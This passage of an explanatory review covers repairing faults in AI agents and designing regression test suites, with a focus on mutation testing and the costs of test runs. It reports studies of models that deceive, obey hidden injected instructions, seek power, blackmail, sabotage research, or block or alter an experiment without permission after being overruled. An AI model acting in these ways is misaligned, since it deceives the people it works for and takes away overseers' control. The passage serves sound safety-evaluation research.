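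Each fault had three to five of these benchmarks. Chen and colleagues scored a method on each one by the share of the possible improvement it achieved,

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

where the baseline is the untrained model's score and 1 is perfect. A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 75% of the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so a method can't rank highly by fixing only one of them.

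The researchers then used another benchmark, hidden from the agents, which had to test the same fault in new scenarios, a new subject area or a new format. The table gives four of the ten faults.

| Fault | Benchmarks used to improve the model | Held-out benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Stating something it privately holds to be false when pressured | Three sets of questions from one honesty benchmark | A separate benchmark with other incentives to deceive |
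| Obeying instructions hidden in material it is processing | Mostly short text tasks | Tasks for an agent that uses tools |
| Seeking power for needless advantage | Text adventure games and a test of goal-seeking | Other games from the same collection |
| Making claims a source doesn't support | Answers and claims based on documents | Checking summaries for consistency |

For all ten faults, the model trained with the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The researchers also ran audits in which another AI invented a new scenario and talked to the model for up to five turns. A judge then scored the model's worst behaviour from 1 to 10 (worst). The selected methods improved the scores for almost every fault and conversation length, and they also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

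In three-turn audits, training lowered the score for obeying hidden instructions from 8.7 to 2.1, but the score for deception only from 7.5 to 5.7. A method from the middle of the deception rankings did about as well in the audits as the top-ranked method, so further gains on the benchmarks brought no visible improvement in the audits. The lowest-ranked deception method tested improved results on every benchmark it was scored on, but its audit score was 8.1, worse than with no training.

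Having several benchmarks was essential. When Chen and colleagues gave a team of agents only one benchmark for hidden instructions, the team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap there. On two benchmarks the team had not used, it closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, the negative figure meaning that the model got worse. They repeated the experiment with three benchmarks of harmful requests, giving one to each team. Each team improved on its own benchmark, but the average change on the others was close to zero. The researchers rejected some methods that scored well by refusing harmless requests too.

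These results are good evidence that a repair can carry over to new tests of the same fault, but Chen and colleagues did not check whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. The repairs probably also made the agents worse at following instructions, since scores for this fell for all ten faults, although each drop was within the margin of error.

### Training on near and distant cases

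Kutasov and colleagues compared training data close to the failing tests with data far from them. They started with Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. For the close data, they generated thousands of similar scenarios in which an agent has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and trained the model on responses that did not use the unethical option.

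In the distant data, a user faces the ethical dilemma and asks the model for advice. The model has no tools and nothing of its own at stake. As the final step in preparing these conversations, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave.

| Training data | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
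| Near scenarios, right action | 15% |
| Near scenarios, right action with ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| The same, with almost three times as much data | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting | 19% |
| Advice to users, with the final rewriting | about 1% |

Training on about 10,000 examples of the right action in very similar scenarios removed only a third of the misbehaviour. Like KataGo's practice against many kinds of ring, this training used variations instead of one recorded failure, but variety alone did not make the repair reliable. Adding explanations of why the action was right helped far more. The explanations were in the visible answer, not the model's private reasoning.

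The advice data matched the best result with 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) instead of about 85 million. Its main advantage was on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour, where the model trained on it scored best overall, ahead of models trained on either the smaller or the larger set of near scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training close to a test is risky because it can hide a problem from the test without reducing it much in general.

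Distance can't be the only cause, because the advice data had little effect without the final rewriting. The two sets also differ in who faces the dilemma, the range of topics and how the researchers produced the answers. The comparison shows that distant data can work better than near data, but not which of these differences matters most.

Anthropic's released models fit the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios similar to the blackmail test and almost never resorted to blackmail in it. In situations very different from those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models, which did not have that training. But these models also differ in many other ways.

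A good score on the old tests doesn't guarantee good behaviour in new settings. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) placed models in a fictional AI laboratory, where an agent must run an experiment after the team has overruled its objections. Claude Opus 4.5, which scores 0% on the older tests, blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs. It told the team every time, which makes this milder than blackmail or secret sabotage. The researchers had adjusted the scenario while testing it on Opus 4.5, so the 40% rate is weak evidence of how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere.

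### Reasons, rules and examples

Examples of the right action can fit more than one principle. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Model Spec Midtraining* by training two copies of a model on identical conversations in which the assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. One copy had first been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to pro-American values. The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The conversations fit either principle, just as the maze mouse's training fit more than one goal, so the documents determined which principle each copy learned.

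Li and colleagues then applied the method to two Qwen models, using the scenario of an email agent that discovers it may be replaced. The training examples were simple conversations with no tools. The table gives average misbehaviour rates.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents explaining the principles, then examples | 5% | 7% |

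The advantage may shrink with more data. When the researchers used as many as 80,000 examples, those with reasoning caught up on Qwen3-32B, and both methods brought misbehaviour close to zero.

Li and colleagues started from five rules and added either the reasons behind them or an equal length of more detailed rules. Both additions reduced misbehaviour, but reasons worked better against one fault, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. On Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of this fault fell from 20% to 2% with reasons and to 12% with detailed rules.

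OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (Korbak, Raymond and colleagues, 2026) reports a negative result. The researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents, many of them fictional, about AIs choosing the right action and their reasons for it. They trained a second copy on documents about AIs choosing the wrong action, and a third on neither set. They then trained all three on mathematics, coding and similar tasks. The copies differed as expected on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, but their average scores in agent tasks did not differ significantly.

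This partly agrees with Li and colleagues, who found that documents alone had much less effect than documents and examples together. It is harder to reconcile with Kutasov and colleagues, who cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% using stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, followed only by general training. The studies differed in the content of their documents, the later training and the tests, and any of these could explain the disagreement.

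The case for teaching reasons is therefore promising but not firm. The anti-scheming study also taught principles, and its training also carried over widely. But the direct comparisons that favour reasons come from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, and they rely heavily on one family of scenarios, in which agents face replacement or a conflict with their goals. The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that training on bare examples of the right action, close to one known test, gives little reason to expect good behaviour elsewhere.

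### Why safe behaviour may carry over less well

Part of the difficulty may lie in safety itself. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, consider the function f that gives the best policy for each task. Its Lipschitz constant is the largest value, over all pairs of different tasks a and b, of

‖f(a) − f(b)‖ / ‖a − b‖,

which is the most the policy can change per unit of change in the task. For a simple class of control problems, they prove that this constant can be arbitrarily larger when the policy must also withstand worst-case disturbances. Two tasks may then be nearly identical and need almost the same ordinary policy but very different safe ones.

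Researchers trained agents to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. The agents included a simulated drone and a language-model agent working in customer-management software. The two teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but on new tasks the agents imitating the safe teacher made considerably larger errors. An agent's ability to do a slightly different task is therefore weak evidence that it will do that task safely.

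Slutzky and colleagues doubt that more training on a limited set of tasks will be enough. They suggest looking for ways to represent tasks and safety requirements that simplify the link between them. Teaching a model the reasons behind its rules may work partly by simplifying that link, but this is speculation.

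## Test suites that must serve the next version of an agent

Developers often save a scenario in which an agent failed and rerun it on every later version, gradually building a regression suite. Agents need such suites because a change made for one purpose can alter behaviour elsewhere. Retraining adjusts the whole network, and Rehan (2026) warns in *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* that editing a language-model agent's instructions to fix one fault often breaks something else unnoticed. Rehan changed the requirements for four business agents and had a coding agent rewrite their instructions. In the successful runs, the new versions passed an average of 97% of the tests for behaviour that should not have changed. The other 3% were possible regressions that a developer might have missed without the tests.

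### Why fixed suites wear out

In *Software Testing Techniques* (1990), the software engineer Boris Beizer named a weakness of fixed test suites the pesticide paradox. Once programmers have fixed every bug a suite can find, the remaining bugs are the ones it misses, just as a pesticide leaves behind the insects it can't kill.

OpenAI has had to replace tests that its models had come to pass almost every time. In the system card for GPT-5, a report on the model's safety tests, OpenAI wrote that its standard tests of requests for disallowed content were no longer useful for detecting small changes in safety, and that it planned to publish results on a harder set instead. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) drops two older sets of prompt-injection tests, which hide malicious instructions in material the model reads, because recent models passed nearly all of them.

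Learned agents complicate Beizer's paradox. A bug in ordinary code usually stays fixed until someone edits that code, but any retraining of an agent can bring back an old failure, so old tests keep some of their value. However, if developers train on the saved scenarios, the tests can stop finding a fault that still exists, as the replay at 20 metres did in the invented braking example.

### Failures of one agent as tests for another

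Most methods for finding failures search for scenarios that defeat one particular policy. Betten and colleagues measured how well such scenarios work as tests of other policies. They used the same training script to train more than 100 policies for each of four simplified Atari games, and set aside 20 strong ones for evaluating the tests. A policy failed a test if its game ended within ten steps.

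When the researchers collected the tests that a single policy had failed, the 20 policies used to judge the tests failed them about 88% of the time in Space Invaders but only about 25% of the time in Breakout. The policies in each game differed only because of chance events in training. A developer who trains a new agent from scratch therefore can't assume that the tests its predecessor failed will be hard for it.

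Betten and colleagues therefore choose tests by running several policies on each candidate. If k of m policies fail scenario x, its difficulty score is

D(x) = k/m if k < m, and D(x) = 0 if k = m.

If every policy fails, the score is zero, because there is no evidence that the scenario is solvable. With five policies, the possible scores are as follows.

| Policies that fail | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
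|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty score | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |

A single policy's result can move a scenario from the top of the ranking to the bottom. If all five policies fail a scenario and the developer adds a sixth that passes it, the score rises from 0 to 5/6, or about 0.83.

Choosing tests with 15 policies instead of one raised the failure rate of the judging policies in all four games. The increase was 5 to 17 percentage points when the candidates came from MDPFuzz, the search tool that Pang and colleagues ran on the aircraft system, and 6 to 23 points when the search itself optimized for a high difficulty score. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of policies, since every policy must run every candidate, but the benefit of each extra policy shrinks. The highest possible score is 0.8 with five policies and 0.95 with twenty.

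Picking the hardest tests can produce an unbalanced suite. In the game Asterix, the judging policies failed 95% of the 2,500 highest-scoring tests, and one policy accounted for 91% of the passes. To get more variety, the researchers sorted the candidates into a grid by how much the policies' runs differed and how confident the policies were, then kept only the hardest in each cell. This raised the number of distinct situations per test from about 2 to 31 in Space Invaders, but it fell slightly in Breakout.

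These results probably overstate the problem for a developer who keeps training the same agent. The agent's next version keeps most of what the current one has learned, and old failures often recurred when Xu and colleagues reran them with finished parking, walking and driving agents. The Breakout result is a better guide when the developer retrains from scratch or switches to a different model.

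### How a total score hides a broken function

Even a suite that contains the right scenarios can miss a regression if the developer looks only at the overall pass rate. Yadav (2026), in *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, tested this by damaging a language-model agent on purpose. The agent handles requests from airline customers, following a written policy and using tools such as one that cancels reservations. Yadav made seven damaged versions:

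- one without the policy's 24-hour cancellation rule
- one with a policy condition reversed
- one without the cancellation tool
- one with a renamed input to a tool
- one with instructions to transfer every customer to a human
- one with only the first 40% of the policy
- one with only the last four turns of the conversation.

Each version ran once through 50 hand-written scenarios and 90 written by a language model. The language model had extracted 30 requirements from the policy and written three scenarios for each: a routine request, an edge case, and a legitimate request that resembles an attack. A suite detected a defect if the pass rate fell by more than ten percentage points and the 95% confidence interval for the drop excluded zero.

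The hand-written suite detected none of the seven defects. The generated suite detected one, in the agent that transferred everybody, whose score dropped by 14 points. This difference is far too small to show that generated tests are better. The generated suite was also larger, and when Yadav drew random sets of 50 scenarios from it, most of the sets detected nothing.

A simple limit explains most of the misses. Suppose a defect can affect only some of a suite's N scenarios, and the undamaged agent passes b of those. The worst the defect can do is turn all b passes into failures, so it can lower the pass rate by at most

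b/N.

A defect that affects only 4 of 90 scenarios can lower the pass rate by at most 4.4 points. An agent that passed 79 scenarios (88%), including those four, would still pass 75 (83%) after failing every scenario that involves the broken function. Chance could easily hide a change of that size. If the results of just twelve other scenarios are coin flips, the difference between two versions' pass rates has a standard deviation of about 2.7 points even without a defect. On its own, a defect would have to turn at least ten passes into failures for the drop in pass rate to exceed a ten-point threshold.

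For five of the seven defects, Yadav could trace which scenarios each should affect. For four of those five, the limit was ten points or less in both suites, so neither suite could have detected the defect's direct effects through its total. The ten-point threshold is a convention, and at five points this would have been true of only one defect. But lowering the threshold would have added only one detection, the renamed input, because the other drops were too small to distinguish from chance.

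The total number of passes can rise even when an agent loses a tool it needs. After the cancellation tool was removed, the agent failed three hand-written scenarios that required the tool and that it had previously passed. Yet its total rose from 25 to 27 out of 50, because chance changes in other scenarios outweighed the loss. When Yadav repeated the experiment with a retail agent, removing a tool made the agent fail all six scenarios that it had passed and that needed the tool, but its total rose from 20 to 21 out of 48.

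Looking only at the affected scenarios made the fault obvious. In the 12 generated scenarios that involved the cancellation tool, the pass rate dropped by 67 points. In the 13 affected scenarios of the hand-written suite, deleting the cancellation rule raised the pass rate by 31 points, because the undamaged agent had applied the rule too strictly and refused requests it should have granted. Accidental improvements like this one can cancel out real regressions in a total.

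The limit covers only the effects that a developer can trace in advance. In the retail test, no hand-written scenario mentioned transfers to a human, so the traced limit for that defect was zero, but the pass rate still fell by 17 points because the agent was transferring customers in scenarios about other things. In the airline scenarios, an automatic check of the final records barely detected this defect, since an agent that does nothing leaves the records correct whenever no change was needed. But a language model that read the conversations recorded a drop of 22 points.

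A test that the agent already fails cannot detect new faults. The undamaged airline agent failed half the hand-written scenarios, so those scenarios could not reveal damage. A scenario the agent still fails belongs on a list of repairs, and it becomes a regression test only once the agent passes it reliably.

### Planting faults to measure a suite

Yadav's experiment is an example of mutation testing, in which testers plant known faults in a system and count how many a test suite detects. Here the mutation changes the agent, not the scenario. A suite's mutation score is the fraction of planted faults it detects, and Yadav's generated suite scored 1/7, or 14%. Testers don't count planted faults that have no effect on behaviour, because no test could detect them.

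The score is more informative when the planted faults resemble real ones. In *µPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) classified the mistakes developers make in reinforcement learning, using 2,787 online posts and code-repository records. They derived 15 kinds of fault from these mistakes and built eight into a tool. For example, one stops training too early, and another changes how much weight the agent gives to future rewards.

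They trained ten normal agents and, for each setting of each fault, ten faulty twins on the same sequence of scenarios. A suite detected the fault in a pair if the faulty agent failed significantly more often than its twin. The researchers then compared a weak suite with a strong one. The weak suite contained the 50 scenarios, out of 200 random ones, that the normal agent had handled most comfortably. For the strong suite, they used a failure predictor like that of Uesato and colleagues to select 100 difficult scenarios. They measured how well the planted faults told the two suites apart with

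sensitivity = (strong score − weak score) / strong score.

The table gives results for one training algorithm in each environment. Sensitivity is an average over individual faults, so it can differ slightly from the value the other two columns imply.

| Environment | Weak suite's score | Strong suite's score | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole-balancing | 66% | 71% | 0.11 |
| Lunar lander | 8% | 73% | 0.90 |
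| Parking | 20% | 95% | 0.80 |
| Humanoid | 0% | 17% | 1.00 |

In the three harder environments, the planted faults showed a clear difference between the suites. But the humanoid's perfect sensitivity is misleading, because even the strong suite missed 83% of the faults. The comparison also favours the strong suite, which had twice as many scenarios and a predictor trained separately for each fault. A saved regression suite has no such advantage, because its scenarios predate the version it tests.

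Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, defines twelve ways to plant faults in language-model agents, such as dropping an instruction, giving a tool a misleading description, switching to an older model or cutting the context short. A theorem in the paper links a suite's mutation score τ to its chance of detecting a real regression:

P(detection) ≥ τ · (1 − e^(−δ/δ₀)).

Here δ is the size of the regression's effect on behaviour, and δ₀ is a scale set by the average effect of one planted fault. If τ is 0.9 and δ is twice δ₀, the chance of detection is at least 0.9 × 0.86, or 78%. With the same τ, if δ is half of δ₀, the chance is at least 35%.

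The theorem assumes a coupling effect, meaning that complicated faults are linked to simple ones of the kind the tester plants, so a suite that detects the simple faults should also detect the complicated ones. This is plausible when somebody has deleted a tool or an instruction, but much less so when a network has memorised the answer to one old failure, because none of the twelve planted faults resembles that. The theorem therefore gives little assurance about such narrow repairs.

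A developer could plant a narrow repair by retraining a copy of the agent on only one recorded failure. This copy would probably pass a suite of exact replays but should fail one with variations. Thomas and colleagues came close to this idea. Their 15 faults include always starting training from the same state, which they say leads to overfitting, but that fault is not among the eight they built into their tool.

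The rule for counting a detection can also inflate a mutation score. Rehan's suites detected 86 to 100% of planted faults, compared with 14% for the better of Yadav's suites, but Rehan counted a fault as detected if even one of a suite's tests failed, and each suite had about 35 to 50. If a sound agent has a 1% chance of failing each of 47 tests, it will fail at least one in 38% of runs of the suite, and Rehan's rule would count each of those runs as a detection. Rehan did first confirm that each planted fault changed the agent's behaviour, which keeps harmless edits from lowering the score.

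The faults a suite misses are often more useful than its score, because each one points to a missing test. In one of three runs, Rehan's suite for a data-analysis agent did not detect that the agent had started making up numbers.

### Tests built from difficult conversations

OpenAI builds some of its safety tests from real use of its models. Its Production Benchmarks contain conversations representative of difficult examples, built around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. According to the September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra, the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". A model that fails 5% of these tests could fail far less often in ordinary conversations.

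Choosing tests from one version's failures also distorts comparisons with the next. Suppose two versions each fail 1% of 10,000 ordinary conversations, with little overlap between their failures. The developers save the first version's 100 failures as tests. The first version fails all 100 again and the second fails about one, so the second looks 100 times better even though they are equally reliable. Adding the second version's 100 failures would remove most of this bias, since each version would then fail about half of the combined suite.

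OpenAI acknowledges a similar effect in its tests of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. It generated the test prompts by having attacking models try to defeat earlier GPT models, so it expected the earlier models to score badly. The size of Astra's lead over them is therefore hard to interpret. However, half the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data, so Astra's high score is better evidence that its defences extend beyond the attacks it trained on.

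For a broader comparison, OpenAI ran Astra on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. Monitors flagged serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol. These tasks are closer to a sample of ordinary work, though they may differ from customers' tasks.

### Designing a suite for the next version

A developer can keep the exact replays and add tests that cover what they miss. The costs depend mainly on the price of each run. Yadav paid $3.17 for 1,120 airline conversations, or about 0.3 cents each, whereas Bhardwaj puts a complex run with a leading model at $5 to $15. The table shows the costs for a hypothetical suite based on 30 old failures of six types.

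| Part of the suite | Runs per version | At 0.3 cents a run | At $5 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 exact replays, ten runs each | 300 | $0.90 | $1,500 |
| 20 held-out variations of each failure, one run each | 600 | $1.80 | $3,000 |
| Random scenarios from ordinary use | 3,000 | $9 | $15,000 |

Exact replays are the easiest part of the suite to build because the scenarios already exist and the developer knows what went wrong in each. They show whether a known failure has returned. Each needs several runs, because one pass may be luck. Yadav reran the seven hand-written scenarios that involved the cancellation tool three times each. The undamaged agent had originally passed three of them, but in the reruns it passed only one of those three again. The apparent damage in these scenarios shrank from 43 points to 14.

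The number of runs a replay needs depends on the size of the change the developer wants to detect. Bhardwaj's formula for comparing two versions gives about 215 runs of each version to detect a fall in one scenario's pass rate from 90% to 80%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the fall. Detecting a fall from 95% to 50% takes only about 13. Ten runs are therefore enough to notice a collapse but not a gradual decline. Bhardwaj also recommends reporting a result as inconclusive when the evidence is too weak. If an agent must pass 85% of runs and passes 45 out of 50, the 95% interval for its true rate is 79% to 96%, so the tester can't yet tell whether it meets the requirement.

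Variations of a scenario the agent once failed test whether a repair also works in similar scenarios. Most of the effort goes into checking that each variation is valid and solvable. Generating them can be cheap (Yadav paid $2.31 for two suites of 90 scenarios), but generated tests can be wrong. In two of Rehan's 24 runs, the generator wrote tests that contradicted each other, so no agent could have passed them all.

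Running many variations once each gives a better estimate of a neighbourhood's failure rate than running a few repeatedly. Suppose the agent always fails half the variations and always passes the rest. With 100 runs, testing ten variations ten times each gives a standard error of 16 percentage points, because the repeats add no information. Testing 100 variations once each reduces it to 5 points.

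Some variations should be held out of training, or the agent may memorise the answers. Rehan's coding agent could see only some of the tests while it rewrote the instructions. The hidden tests included rewordings and borderline cases. In the successful runs, the agents passed all the visible tests, and they passed 97% of the hidden ones under the original requirements but only 78% after the requirements changed.

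Holding out tests leaves less data for training, and the hidden tests don't stay independent forever. Once developers train on a hidden test that the agent failed, or repeatedly choose versions by their hidden scores, those scores become too optimistic and the developers need new tests. Random variations from the same generator may also resemble the training set too closely. Developers can reduce this risk by holding out a whole kind of variation, such as one direction of approach to a school bus, and by using a different generator for some tests.

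**Results by failure type.** In the invented suite, each of the six types has 100 variations. If the agent begins to fail 30 more variations of one type, that type's failure rate rises by 30 points but the overall rate rises by only 5. Somebody has to define the types and assign each failure to one, and the smaller groups give less precise estimates. More groups also mean more false alarms. With 20 types and a 5% error rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Bhardwaj's remedy is the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence from each group as the number of groups rises. This makes real regressions harder to detect unless the developer pays for more runs.

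A developer can't estimate the failure rate in ordinary use from past failures, so they also need a random sample of ordinary scenarios or importance sampling. This part of the hypothetical suite takes the most resources. It has 3,000 random runs so that a failure as rare as one in 1,000 will probably show up. A developer who only wants to know whether an old fault has returned can leave this sample out.

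### The case for a small fixed suite

If runs are expensive, the full suite in the table would cost $19,500 for every new version. Bhardwaj's example, 50 scenarios with 100 runs each, would cost between $25,000 and $75,000. A developer who changes an agent several times a day can't afford that. Bhardwaj reports that stopping a test as soon as the evidence is clear reduced the number of runs by 78%, but even a fifth of those costs is a lot for a minor edit. Running a few replays after every change may prevent more harm than running a thorough suite twice a year.

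A fixed suite also makes versions easier to compare. If the tests change between versions, a better score may only mean that the new tests are easier. OpenAI cautions that scores from its earlier system cards are generally not comparable with its latest ones, because its policies, graders and datasets change over time. A developer who updates a suite can avoid this problem by rerunning the previous version of the agent on the new tests, but this roughly doubles the number of test runs.

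Old failures can be good tests even when replayed unchanged. In the first parking experiment, replaying them found more failures than any search did. Some are also worth keeping because a repeat would be especially serious, for example if a robotaxi drove past a school bus again after a recall.

The best compromise for most developers is probably to run a small set of replays after every change and save the variations for major updates. They would continue with a new version only if it passed the replays, and would base the decision to release it on the held-out tests. They should add each newly failed scenario to the replays once the agent passes it reliably. If the set grows too large, they can remove near-duplicate tests of the same fault before old tests that always pass, because the old tests may still catch a failure that returns.
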